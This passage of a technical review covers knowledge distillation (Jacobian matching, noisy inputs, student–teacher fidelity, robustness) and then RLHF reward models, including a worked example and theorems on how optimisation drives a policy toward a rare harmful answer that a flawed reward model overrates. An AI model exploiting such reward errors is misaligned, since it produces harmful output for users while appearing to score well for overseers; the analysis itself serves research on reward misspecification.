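| Labels, outputs and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |

Adding the Jacobian term to output matching raised test accuracy by more than six percentage points with five images per class, but lowered it by two with the full data. One possible reason for the drop is that a four-layer student is too small to match both outputs and gradients. Another is the equal weighting, which may have suited the small data sets better than the large one.

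Srinivas and Fleuret also used a network trained on ImageNet to help a different kind of network learn to classify indoor scenes. When they computed the Jacobian loss from the final outputs, training did not reduce it at all. They suspected that the signal from the second backward pass fades as it passes through many layers. They had more success computing the loss from inner "attention maps", which record how strongly a layer responds at each location in the image. With ten images per class, the Jacobian term raised accuracy from 28.35 to 29.25 per cent. But training reduced the Jacobian loss by only 26 per cent at the shallowest layer they tried and by 1 per cent at the deepest. A student can therefore benefit from a derivative term even when most of the mismatch in derivatives remains.

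### Noisy inputs as a substitute

Srinivas and Fleuret also claim that matching Jacobians is equivalent to ordinary distillation with noise added to the inputs, and they use this equivalence to choose the loss for their Jacobian term. Deriving the equivalence shows the conditions under which it holds.

Let h = f − g be the output gap for a single output, and add random noise ξ to the input. Each coordinate of ξ is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To second order,

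h(x + ξ) ≈ h + ∇h·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h, and everything on the right is evaluated at x. Squaring this and keeping terms up to the second power of the noise gives

h(x + ξ)² ≈ h² + 2h(∇h·ξ) + (∇h·ξ)² + h·ξᵀHξ

Now average over the noise. The second term disappears because ξ is as likely to point one way as the other. The average of (∇h·ξ)² is σ²‖∇h‖², and the average of ξᵀHξ is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, written tr H. So

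average of h(x + ξ)² ≈ h² + σ²‖∇h‖² + σ²·h·tr H

The first term is output matching and the second is derivative matching. The third depends on curvature and is of the same order in σ as the second. Srinivas and Fleuret omit it because their proof expands the networks only to first order. It vanishes where the outputs agree or where the curvatures in the different directions sum to zero. A ReLU network has no curvature inside any one of its linear pieces, but noise that moves the input across a boundary between pieces reintroduces curvature.

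If the gap is h(x) = 0.1 − x² and σ = 0.1, the slope at x = 0 is zero, so without the curvature term the noisy loss there would equal the clean loss, 0.01. The curvature term is 0.01 × 0.1 × (−2) = −0.002, and the exact noisy loss is 0.0083. The noise lowers the loss because the gap shrinks on both sides of x = 0.

The rippled surrogate x + 0.01 sin(200x) is a more troubling case because noisy distillation does not penalize its slope error. Suppose the original is f(x) = x and the training inputs are spread evenly along the line. Adding noise leaves them spread evenly, so the average squared output gap stays at 0.00005 however much noise there is. In the formula, the average squared slope error of 2 cancels the average of h·h″, which is −2. A direct derivative penalty would be 40,000 times the output loss.

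Noise therefore acts like derivative matching mainly when the training inputs are far apart relative to the size of the noise and the student already fits them. If the inputs are dense, the student is already trained on neighbouring points without added noise. This is consistent with the CIFAR-100 results, where the benefit of the Jacobian term disappeared as the amount of training data grew.

### Choosing the perturbation with a gradient

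Random noise has a further weakness with images, because most random directions lead away from anything resembling a photograph. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, used the teacher's gradient to choose the direction. They gave the teacher's outputs random weights between −1 and 1, took the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the image, and moved the image a small step in that direction. They then ran both teacher and student on the altered image and trained the student with the usual distillation loss.

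They also measured Jacobian alignment, which most earlier work had not. Training with ordinary random noise barely improved students' alignment with their teachers, whereas training with gradient-guided perturbations clearly improved it. In their main CIFAR-100 experiment, a student made up of four subnetworks learned from four separate teachers whose combined accuracy was 82.52 per cent. The student reached 80.51 per cent with plain distillation, 80.39 with random noise and 81.88 with guided perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the guided perturbations did not raise accuracy but did improve the students' probabilities. The method can miss a direction in which the student responds and the teacher does not, because it samples the directions in which the teacher responds.

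In *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks*, Jafari, Rezagholizadeh and Ghodsi (2023) replaced the Jacobian with the gradient of the squared distance between the two networks' outputs. They moved training inputs along this gradient to increase the disagreement between student and teacher, then added the new inputs to the training set. On MNIST, a student with five hidden units reached 91.45 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.04 per cent for distillation on randomly perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.74 to 92.60 per cent.

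Jafari and colleagues describe this gradient as a proxy for the networks' Jacobians, but by the chain rule it equals 2(J_g − J_f)ᵀ(g − f), where each row of a Jacobian corresponds to one output. The gradient is therefore zero wherever the outputs agree, even if the Jacobians are completely different. It works well for finding output errors between the training points, and the method is best understood as matching outputs on better-chosen inputs.

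Some losses contain gradients but measure even less of how a student responds to its input. *CLIP-KD* (2023) distils models that match pictures with captions, and one of its losses compares the teacher's and student's gradients of the training loss with respect to the picture and caption embeddings. Those embeddings are the encoders' outputs, so the gradients can be calculated from outputs alone, without differentiating through either encoder.

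### From small classifiers to language models

The 2017 and 2018 experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards, and most distillation still relies on outputs. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, a study of a distilled image generator, notes that distillation objectives as of 2026 control a student's output error but offer no guarantee about its Jacobian. Derivative matching has nevertheless spread to new settings, including transcoders, which are interpretable replacements for single layers of a language model.

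Wang, Li and Sun (2022), in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted derivative matching to BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text. They took the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each token's embedding and scaled it to a standard length, so the student had to match its direction but not its size. The six-layer student used a frozen copy of the twelve-layer teacher's embeddings, so both models had the same input space. They had to switch off dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, because it shifts the student's average gradient by an amount that depends on curvature.

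Wang and colleagues raised the average score on a set of language tasks from 83.1 with plain distillation to 83.5 by matching gradients, and to 83.7 by also matching them at inner layers. With dropout switched back on, the average fell to 83.2. Gradient matching affected the derivatives much more than accuracy. The correlation between the student's and teacher's gradient-based word-importance scores rose from 0.31 to at least 0.50.

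*DeepLight* (2026) extends Sobolev training to an image-to-image network that acts as a surrogate for a simulation of light passing through tissue. Matching the Jacobian along one random direction per training image was enough to improve both the accuracy of the network's derivatives and its performance on new data.

Theoretical results are less encouraging. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed two-layer networks in which the hidden layer is random and only the output weights are trained. They calculated the test error as the numbers of inputs, parameters and training points grow in proportion, and checked the results against simulations. Gradient data helped mainly when the network had few parameters relative to the amount of data. In networks with many more parameters than training points, it improved the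 predicted gradients only slightly and made the predicted values worse.

This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-100 table, where adding the Jacobian term to output matching raised accuracy when data were scarce relative to the number of parameters, but lowered it with the full data. The frozen hidden layer may explain the difference, since a real student can use gradient data to learn better features. Either way, extra derivative data does not reliably improve a student's outputs.

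### Perturbed inputs in pretraining

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended noisy distillation to pretraining, the stage at which a language model first learns from large amounts of text, in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*. Their students started from random weights and learned to match a teacher's distribution over the next token. Both models received perturbed text for an early part of training, and the rest was ordinary distillation.

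Because there are no small steps between tokens, the researchers fed each model a weighted mixture of token embeddings. "Token noise" adds small random amounts of eight other tokens to each token. "Parallel blending" mixes two documents position by position, and "adjacent blending" merges each pair of neighbouring tokens into one position.

| Perturbation | Gain, student with 135 million parameters | Gain, student with 0.5 billion parameters |
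|---|---|---|
| Adjacent blending | 0.025 nats | 0.020 nats |
| Token noise | 0.019 nats | 0.012 nats |
| Parallel blending | 0.018 nats | 0.012 nats |

The gains are reductions in loss on unseen text relative to standard distillation, with each method at its best setting. Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.025 nats means that the student gives the correct next token about 2.5 per cent more probability on average. That is small, but distillation itself improved the smaller student by only 0.017 nats over training without a teacher. Two repeats of the best run at the larger size gave gains of 0.021 and 0.019 nats. At that size, average accuracy on seven tasks also rose by about one percentage point. The gains persisted when training repeated a limited set of text 16 times, and when Cai and colleagues compressed the finished students' weights to four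 bits.

Too little noise hardly changes the teacher's predictions, while too much makes them uninformative, and the student then does worse than with standard distillation. Cai and colleagues found the useful range of noise by trial and error.

Anyone who knew the noise derivation might credit these gains to better-matched derivatives. Cai and colleagues tested where they came from by changing which model read the noisy text. The table sets their results for the smaller student beside the slope term that each arrangement adds to a squared-error loss. (Their actual loss is the KL divergence, but the same reasoning applies.)

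| Which model's input has noise | Slope term in the loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the same noise | σ²‖∇f − ∇g‖² | 0.015 nats |
| Both, with separate noise | σ²(‖∇f‖² + ‖∇g‖²) | 0.017 nats |
| Teacher only | σ²‖∇f‖² | About 90% of the gain with shared noise |
| Student only | σ²‖∇g‖² | About a third of the gain with shared noise |

Only the first arrangement rewards the student for matching the teacher's slopes. With separate noise, the product of the two slopes averages to zero, and the remaining term is smallest when the student's slope is zero. Yet separate noise produced just as large a gain as the first arrangement.

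The teacher-only result is even harder to reconcile with derivative matching. The student sees clean text, so its response to a perturbation never enters the loss. For squared error,

average of |f(x + ξ) − g(x)|² = |f̄(x) − g(x)|² + the variance of f(x + ξ)

where f̄(x) is the teacher's average output over the noise. The student cannot change the variance, so the best it can do is to match f̄(x), a smoothed version of the teacher's output. This is still output matching, with a different target, and it produced nearly all of the gain.

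Other explanations also had little support. Adding noise without a teacher gained only 0.003 nats, as did making the teacher's predictions on clean text equally uncertain. Starting with a weaker teacher did not help. Cai and colleagues suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. Consistent with this, averaging four noisy predictions into one target reduced the gain from 0.012 to 0.008 nats, although differences this small are comparable to the variation between runs.

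They also measured the derivatives more directly, by moving each input a small step along the noise direction and recording how the student's and teacher's next-token distributions changed. The correlation between the two changes was at most about 0.03 for every student, whether or not it had trained with noise.

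## What distilled students keep of their teachers

If a company releases a small distilled model and keeps its teacher private, outsiders can test only the student. How much they can infer about the teacher from those tests depends on the student's fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong. The student's accuracy is weak evidence about the teacher, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

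In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity as the share of test inputs on which teacher and student give the same top answer, and also as the average KL divergence between their probabilities. They warned that agreement needs a baseline, because a model with 95 per cent accuracy and one with 75 per cent must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs even if neither was distilled from the other. As a control, they distilled a second student from an unrelated teacher. This student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

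*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet using only the labels agreed with a 34-layer network on 76.8 per cent of images. Distillation raised this to 81.2 per cent, so most of the agreement came from learning the same task.

### Students that could have matched their teachers

Low fidelity could be due to the student's small size. To test this, Stanton and colleagues gave student and teacher the same architecture, so that an exact copy was possible. The teachers, trained on only 200 handwritten digits, were about 85 per cent accurate. Students trained on the teachers' answers to hundreds of thousands of images agreed with them on over 99 per cent of test digits.

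With 56-layer networks on CIFAR-100, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80 per cent, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. Adding more images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. The student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the student doesn't copy the teacher exactly.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet and IMDB, a set of film reviews that the models classify as positive or negative. Some teachers were ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

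| Data | Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

In the first row, the student's accuracy closely matches the teacher's, but its individual mistakes match less well. The two networks disagree on 14.5 per cent of images, so the teacher could be right and the student wrong on up to 7 per cent of all images, which would be more than a quarter of the student's errors.

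Conclusions about interventions are even less secure. Suppose someone alters images to see whether their labels change. Even if the networks agree on 85.5 per cent of the images before the alteration and 85.5 per cent after it, they are guaranteed to agree both times on only 71 per cent.

Stanton and colleagues found that doubling the student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by only two or three percentage points. Varying the training images also helped little, and the best recipe reached 86 per cent agreement with a five-network teacher on CIFAR-100. The main problem was that students did not match their teachers even on the images they trained on. A 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same design on 79 per cent of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3 per cent after 5,000.

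They then started the student's training from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25 per cent of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5 per cent, it reached nearly 100 per cent agreement with the teacher, so a faithful student existed but ordinary training had not found it.

Capacity can still matter for very small students. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced in physics experiments. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models, and cut the KL divergence by more than half on average. But a student with only a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher as the same network trained without distillation.

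*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again used students with the same architecture as their teachers, but varied the amount of training data. On small data sets, the students that gained most from distillation also agreed most with their teachers, though agreement never reached 100 per cent.

### Language models

Fidelity is harder to define for a language model, because small differences accumulate as it generates text. If a student had a 98 per cent chance of choosing the teacher's token at each step, its chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly would be only 13 per cent. Some of the other answers would mean the same thing in different words. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) therefore compares complete responses, and describes next-token agreement as only a local measure of fidelity.

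*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares the reasoning that students and teachers write out, using word overlap and similarity in meaning. Distilled students resembled their teachers more than students with only ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between this resemblance and the students' performance was weak and not statistically significant. A good score on a reasoning test is therefore little evidence that a student reasons as its teacher does.

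Other properties can change without affecting the score. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that compressing a model can alter its fairness and social biases in ways that standard tests miss. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should treat distillation as lossy and report the losses that matter for the intended use. Its examples include leaks of private data from distilled language models and differences in behaviour between code models and their students.

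These comparisons use unmodified prompts. Cai and colleagues came closer to an intervention by applying small perturbations to both models' inputs, and the student's and teacher's responses to them were almost uncorrelated.

### The derivatives of a distilled image generator

*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* reports a rare direct measurement of how well a large student preserves its teacher's Jacobian. The teacher, SDXL-Base, uses a text prompt to turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. The student, SDXL-Lightning, needs 4 steps, compared with the teacher's 20 in this test. The researchers gave both models the same 100 prompts and starting noise.

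The input was the prompt's embedding, and the output was the latent, a list of 65,536 numbers that a decoder turns into an image. As in Sobolev training, the researchers avoided computing the full Jacobian by comparing the gradients of randomly weighted sums of the outputs, using ten sums for each prompt. They divided the typical difference between the models by the typical size of the student's values, separately for outputs and gradients.

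| Prompts | Relative output error | Relative Jacobian error |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.753 | 25.09 |
| 84, without outliers | 0.753 | 3.27 |
| 22 photographic, without outliers | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| 21 cartoon, without outliers | 0.92 | 3.75 |

The figure of 25.09 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.58 to 43.40, because a few prompts dominate it. The figure of 3.27, which excludes outliers, has an interval from 2.12 to 4.42. But the researchers identified outliers by the ratio of Jacobian error to output error, so they removed the prompts with the most extreme values of the quantity they were measuring. The lower figure describes the 84 per cent of prompts with less extreme ratios, and someone optimising an image cannot assume that their prompt is among them.

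Output error was a poor guide to Jacobian error. A photographic prompt about a boy on a beach had an output error of 0.67 and a Jacobian error of 1.03. For a prompt about a cartoon of a child flying a kite, the output error was somewhat higher, at 0.92, but the Jacobian error was 182.5.

The outputs were not close either. If the two models' latents had equal norms, an error of 0.753 would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.72. The test therefore does not show what happens to derivatives when a student's outputs match its teacher's almost perfectly.

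The error of 25 is relative to the size of the student's gradients. Two vectors of equal length can differ by at most twice that length, so the teacher's gradients must have been much larger than the student's. Dividing by the size of the teacher's gradients instead would have given an error of about 1, the same as for a student whose output does not depend on the prompt at all.

The samplers, the procedures that turn noise into an image, may explain part of this. SDXL-Base ran with a guidance setting of 7.5, which exaggerates the prompt's influence at every step and so enlarges the derivatives. SDXL-Lightning ran without guidance because it was trained to imitate guided images directly. The models also used different rules for moving from one step to the next. A perfect student would reproduce the teacher's derivatives despite these differences, but the experiment cannot separate the effect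 of distillation from that of the samplers. Running SDXL-Base with both sets of settings would help separate the two effects.

For someone optimising through the student, the natural threshold is a relative error of 1. Let a be the student's gradient, b the teacher's, and r the length of b − a divided by the length of a. Then

a · b ≥ |a|²(1 − r)

If r is below 1, a small step along the student's gradient is guaranteed to improve the teacher's objective too. That guarantee does not hold above 1, and the average error exceeded 1 for every style of prompt. The step may still improve the teacher's objective, for example if the teacher's gradient points the same way but is longer. Cosine similarity would distinguish that case from one where the gradient points the wrong way. The gradient also depends on the objective, and a real objective may weight the latent's numbers very differently than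 a random draw does.

Averaging over more generated images does not solve the problem, because it reduces the random noise in the gradient but leaves the bound on its bias unchanged. The paper proves that, under some smoothness conditions, this bias is at most a constant times the Jacobian error plus a constant times the output error.

People optimise through students anyway because differentiating through teachers takes so much memory and time. In the paper's main application, the researchers adjusted a sketch so that a generator would turn it into equal numbers of male and female portraits. With a two-step student, SDXL-Turbo, this took 43 gigabytes of memory and 4.4 hours. They estimated that a 30-step teacher would need 372 gigabytes and 66 hours. The optimised sketch produced 49.3 per cent male portraits, but they generated those portraits with the same student, so the result does not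 show that the sketch would have this effect on SDXL-Base.

### Robust teachers and worst-case changes

Changes to an image that are too small to notice can make a classifier fail if they are chosen to do the most damage. A robust classifier gives the same answer under these worst-case changes. Since derivatives describe the response to small changes, a student that matches a robust teacher's derivatives might inherit its robustness.

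Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, tested this with students trained only on unaltered images. The training penalised the squared difference between the student's and teacher's input gradients. It also rewarded the student when a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two sets of gradients apart, classified the student's gradients as the teacher's.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.0 per cent accurate on unaltered images and 0 per cent accurate under worst-case changes. A student with a robust teacher scored 88.7 and 43.0 per cent on the same two measures. This was close to a network trained directly on worst-case images, which scored 87.3 and 45.3 per cent. The teacher had learned a different image task, and a version of it adapted to CIFAR-10 scored only 77.2 and 22.5 per cent.

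The student was almost twice as robust as its teacher, so its responses to worst-case changes cannot have followed the teacher's closely. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy under worst-case changes was 3.9 per cent with only the penalty on gradient differences, 16.0 per cent with only the discriminator, and 21.7 per cent with both. Having gradients that looked like those of a robust network seems to have mattered more than matching this teacher's gradients on each image.

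Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, came closer to matching the responses themselves. For a worst-case change δ, their extra loss compares

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) with g(x + δ) − g(x − δ)

where f is the teacher and g the student. If the comparison uses ordinary distance, this is exactly the intervention error for a move from x − δ to x + δ. Lee and colleagues describe it as an indirect way to match gradients, and report that matching them directly was ineffective. The two are nearly equivalent here because robust networks have little curvature at this scale. For three robust teachers, a linear prediction of the output after a small random change missed by only 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of the output's size.

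They added this loss to several existing methods that train a student on a robust teacher's outputs. The table shows results for two of these, ARD and AdaAD, on CIFAR-100.

| Training method | Cosine similarity of gradients | Output distance after random change | Output distance after worst-case change | Accuracy under worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 0.439 | 0.239 | 0.285 | 24.77% |
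| ARD with the extra loss | 0.571 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 28.79% |
| AdaAD | 0.567 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 28.06% |
| AdaAD with the extra loss | 0.643 | 0.129 | 0.186 | 30.32% |

The distance between the student's and teacher's outputs after a worst-case change fell by 46 per cent for ARD and 27 per cent for AdaAD. These distances include any gap that existed before the change, so they do not isolate the intervention error. Output matching alone did not achieve the same alignment. When Lee and colleagues varied how much weight AdaAD gave to unaltered and altered images, the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.568.

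The teacher in these experiments was 38.83 per cent accurate under worst-case changes, well above any of its students. An auditor who tested only a student would have underestimated this teacher's robustness but overestimated that of the teacher used by Chan and colleagues.

Gradient alignment also matters between models that were not distilled from each other. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found that an input change that harms one classifier's performance is more likely to affect another's if their gradients are well aligned.

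### Matching explanations as well as answers

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained students to give the same explanations as their teachers. For most of their standard networks, the explanation was a GradCAM map, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark the parts of an image that supported an answer. They added a penalty to the ordinary distillation loss:

λ · (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations)

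where λ sets the penalty's weight and both maps explain the teacher's top answer. This constrains far less than a full Jacobian, because it covers one class and ignores the overall strength of the response.

| ImageNet images per class | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, with explanations | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
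| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

The benefit was large when data were scarce and almost disappeared with the full data set. The same was true of Srinivas and Fleuret's Jacobian losses.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also trained students on images whose backgrounds almost always indicated the correct class, then tested them on images that reversed this association. The teacher had learned to ignore the background. Students trained to match the teacher's explanations were more accurate on the test images than ordinary distilled students and agreed with the teacher more often. These results are better evidence of fidelity than similar explanations would be, because the students were trained to produce similar explanations, and a network's gradient map can change without its answers changing.

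Explanation matching also gave the student a property that its architecture lacked. Some vision transformers produce noticeably different explanations when the image shifts by a few pixels. When one of these was trained to match the explanations of a convolutional network, which handles shifts more consistently, its explanations largely moved with the image.

### Which studies measured an intervention

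Some of these studies came closer than others to changing something and comparing the effects on the teacher and the student. Any changes they made were to inputs, although other researchers have trained students on altered internal activations.

| Study | Change | Comparison | Intervention or proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | None at test time | Answers and probabilities of student and teacher | Proxy |
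| *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* | None | Written responses of student and teacher | Proxy |
| *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* | None | Outputs and derivatives at fixed prompts | Proxy |
| Chan and colleagues | Worst-case changes to images | Accuracy of each model separately | Intervention, but no measure of agreement with the teacher |
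| Lee and colleagues | Random and worst-case changes to images | Outputs of student and teacher after the change | Intervention |
| Demontis and colleagues | Damaging changes found on one classifier | Effect on another classifier | Intervention |
| Parchami-Araghi and colleagues | Reversed link between background and class | Student's accuracy and agreement with the teacher | Intervention on the distribution of inputs |

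## Reward models fitted to preferences and then optimised

Engineers can compare a distilled student with its teacher on any input. But to fit a reward model, they depend on people's judgements, which are slow to collect and are usually choices between two answers to the same prompt.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that

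probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained their reward models in the usual way, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected answer) − r(x, chosen answer)))

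Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted preference probabilities nor the loss. The comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Fitting a reward model is a kind of output matching, but it matches finite differences in the output, where each step replaces one answer with another.

Comparisons also measure large reward differences poorly. With a reward difference of 5, raters would choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons, and with a difference of 10, about once in 22,000. A data set of ordinary size is too small to distinguish these cases. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They argue that the error in the learned reward can grow without limit even when the loss is as low as possible, because raters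 record which answer is better but not by how much.

### Training a policy against the scores

The model that writes the answers is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference, and b sets its strength. The policy that maximises this expression is

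π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to x multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the constants that the comparisons leave undetermined do no harm.

Nobody can evaluate this formula for every possible answer, so engineers adjust the policy's parameters by gradient ascent. For a single prompt, the gradient of the average reward is

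∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = average over sampled answers of r(y) ∇log π(y)

The ∇ here is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The reward model gives one number for each sampled answer, which a human rater could supply instead. This update does not use the reward model's derivative with respect to its input, unlike methods that tune an image or an embedding by following a scorer's gradient.

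Since the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, ∇log π averages to zero, and subtracting a constant from r leaves the gradient unchanged. For two independently sampled answers y and y′, this lets us write

gradient = ½ · average of [r(y) − r(y′)] · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)]

The true reward r* has a gradient of the same form. Subtracting one from the other shows that the error in the policy's gradient depends on

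[r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

which is, apart from its sign, the intervention error for replacing y′ with y. A useful reward model must therefore match a set of finite differences, and the current policy determines which ones. The KL penalty adds a term to the gradient, but that term does not involve the reward model.

The rippled surrogate x + 0.01 sin(200x) would make a good reward model for a true reward of x, even though its slopes are wrong, because its output error never exceeds 0.01.

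### A rare answer with an inflated score

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Answer A has a true reward of 1 and a learned score of 1 from the reward model. Answer C is harmful and has a true reward of −9 but a learned score of 2. The reference policy produces C with probability 0.001.

The average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011. Only about one in 500 random pairs of answers contains both A and C, the comparison that would expose the mistake. After training, the ratio of C's probability to A's is (0.001/0.999) · e^(1/b).

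| Policy | Probability of C | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.99 |
| b = 1 | 0.003 | 1.003 | 0.97 |
| b = 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.13 | −0.29 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.96 | −8.57 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned score rises and the true reward falls sharply. The reward model is the same in every row, so its intervention error for replacing A with C is always 11. But at b = 0.1, its average error on the optimised policy's answers is about 10.5, nearly a thousand times its error on the reference policy's answers.

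The table shows the result of training that reaches the optimum, which training may not do. If training samples 100 answers per update, about 90 per cent of the first updates would include no C. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has a 1.6 per cent chance of returning C for N = 16 and a 63 per cent chance for N = 1,000. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest learned reward possible for a given KL divergence, while two common policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

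The change in average true reward at the optimum equals the covariance, over the reference policy's answers, between the true reward and the weight exp(r/b)/(average of exp(r/b)). One could therefore predict the effect of training from the reference policy's answers, given a trusted rating for each. The estimate converges slowly when b is small, which is when it matters most. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no C, in which case the formula would predict no change.

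Averaging the scores of several reward models helps if their errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the resulting policy approaches the one that the average reward model would produce. That policy is ideal only if the models have no shared bias, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all make, such as overrating C.

### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low average error rules out this kind of failure. They measure the failure by regret, the true reward lost by using the policy trained on the learned reward instead of the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. The error is the average gap between learned and true rewards over a data distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. D is "safe" for an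 error ε and a regret L if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L.

Their first theorem is reassuring. If D gives every possible answer some probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe. The average error can approach zero only if the error on each answer does too, and at some point the learned reward must favour the right answers. For a single prompt, their condition for safety reduces to

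ε < (smallest probability of any answer under D) · L/√2

In the example, the theorem's threshold is about 0.0007 for L = 1. The smallest error that makes C tie with A comes from overrating C by 10, which is 0.001 on this scale, so the theorem's threshold is close to the real one. The reward model in the example has an error of 0.0011.

For a language model, the threshold is so small that no test could confirm an error that low. For example, a 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.01 has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

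The second result fixes ε and L in advance. If a policy has a regret of at least L and its answers have a total probability below ε under D, then D is unsafe, because a reward model can give those answers the top scores and be right about everything else. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost no examples of some of them.

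If there are at least 1/ε such bad policies and no two of them have an answer in common, then every data distribution is unsafe. Under any distribution, the probabilities of the policies' answers add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's answers must have a total probability of ε or less. For an error of ε = 0.01, a hundred distinct harmful styles would be enough.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with Bradley-Terry fitting and a KL penalty, for any reference policy that gives a sufficiently low probability to some bad answer to each prompt. If the reward model in the example had given C a score of 10 instead of 2, its average error would have risen only from 0.011 to 0.019, but the policy trained with b = 1, which had seemed safe, would produce C 89 per cent of the time. Their positive theorem for penalised training is also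 weaker than the one without a penalty, because it guarantees only that training with a sufficiently accurate reward model produces a policy with less regret than the reference policy.

These are worst-case results: a distribution counts as unsafe if it allows a single bad reward model, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri's summary leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

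### Measuring error where the policy will go

An obvious response is to give more weight to errors on the answers that the trained policy will favour. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analysed this idea in a simplified setting. The inputs are random vectors, and the true reward depends only on an input's position along one hidden direction, which a two-layer network has to discover. They prove that the true reward lost through imperfect fitting is at most

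(2M/b) · K · smallest value over c of the weighted error of (r − r* − c)

where M is the largest size of the true reward and c is any constant. The weighted error is a root-mean-square error that gives more weight to inputs with high rewards. K is large if the weighted data rarely include the inputs that the learned policy favours.

K is essential to the bound because an overrated bad answer adds almost nothing to the weighted error if the weights depend on the true reward. In the example with b = 1, the weighted error is tiny, but K is large because the learned policy produces C about 60,000 times as often as a policy trained on the true reward would.

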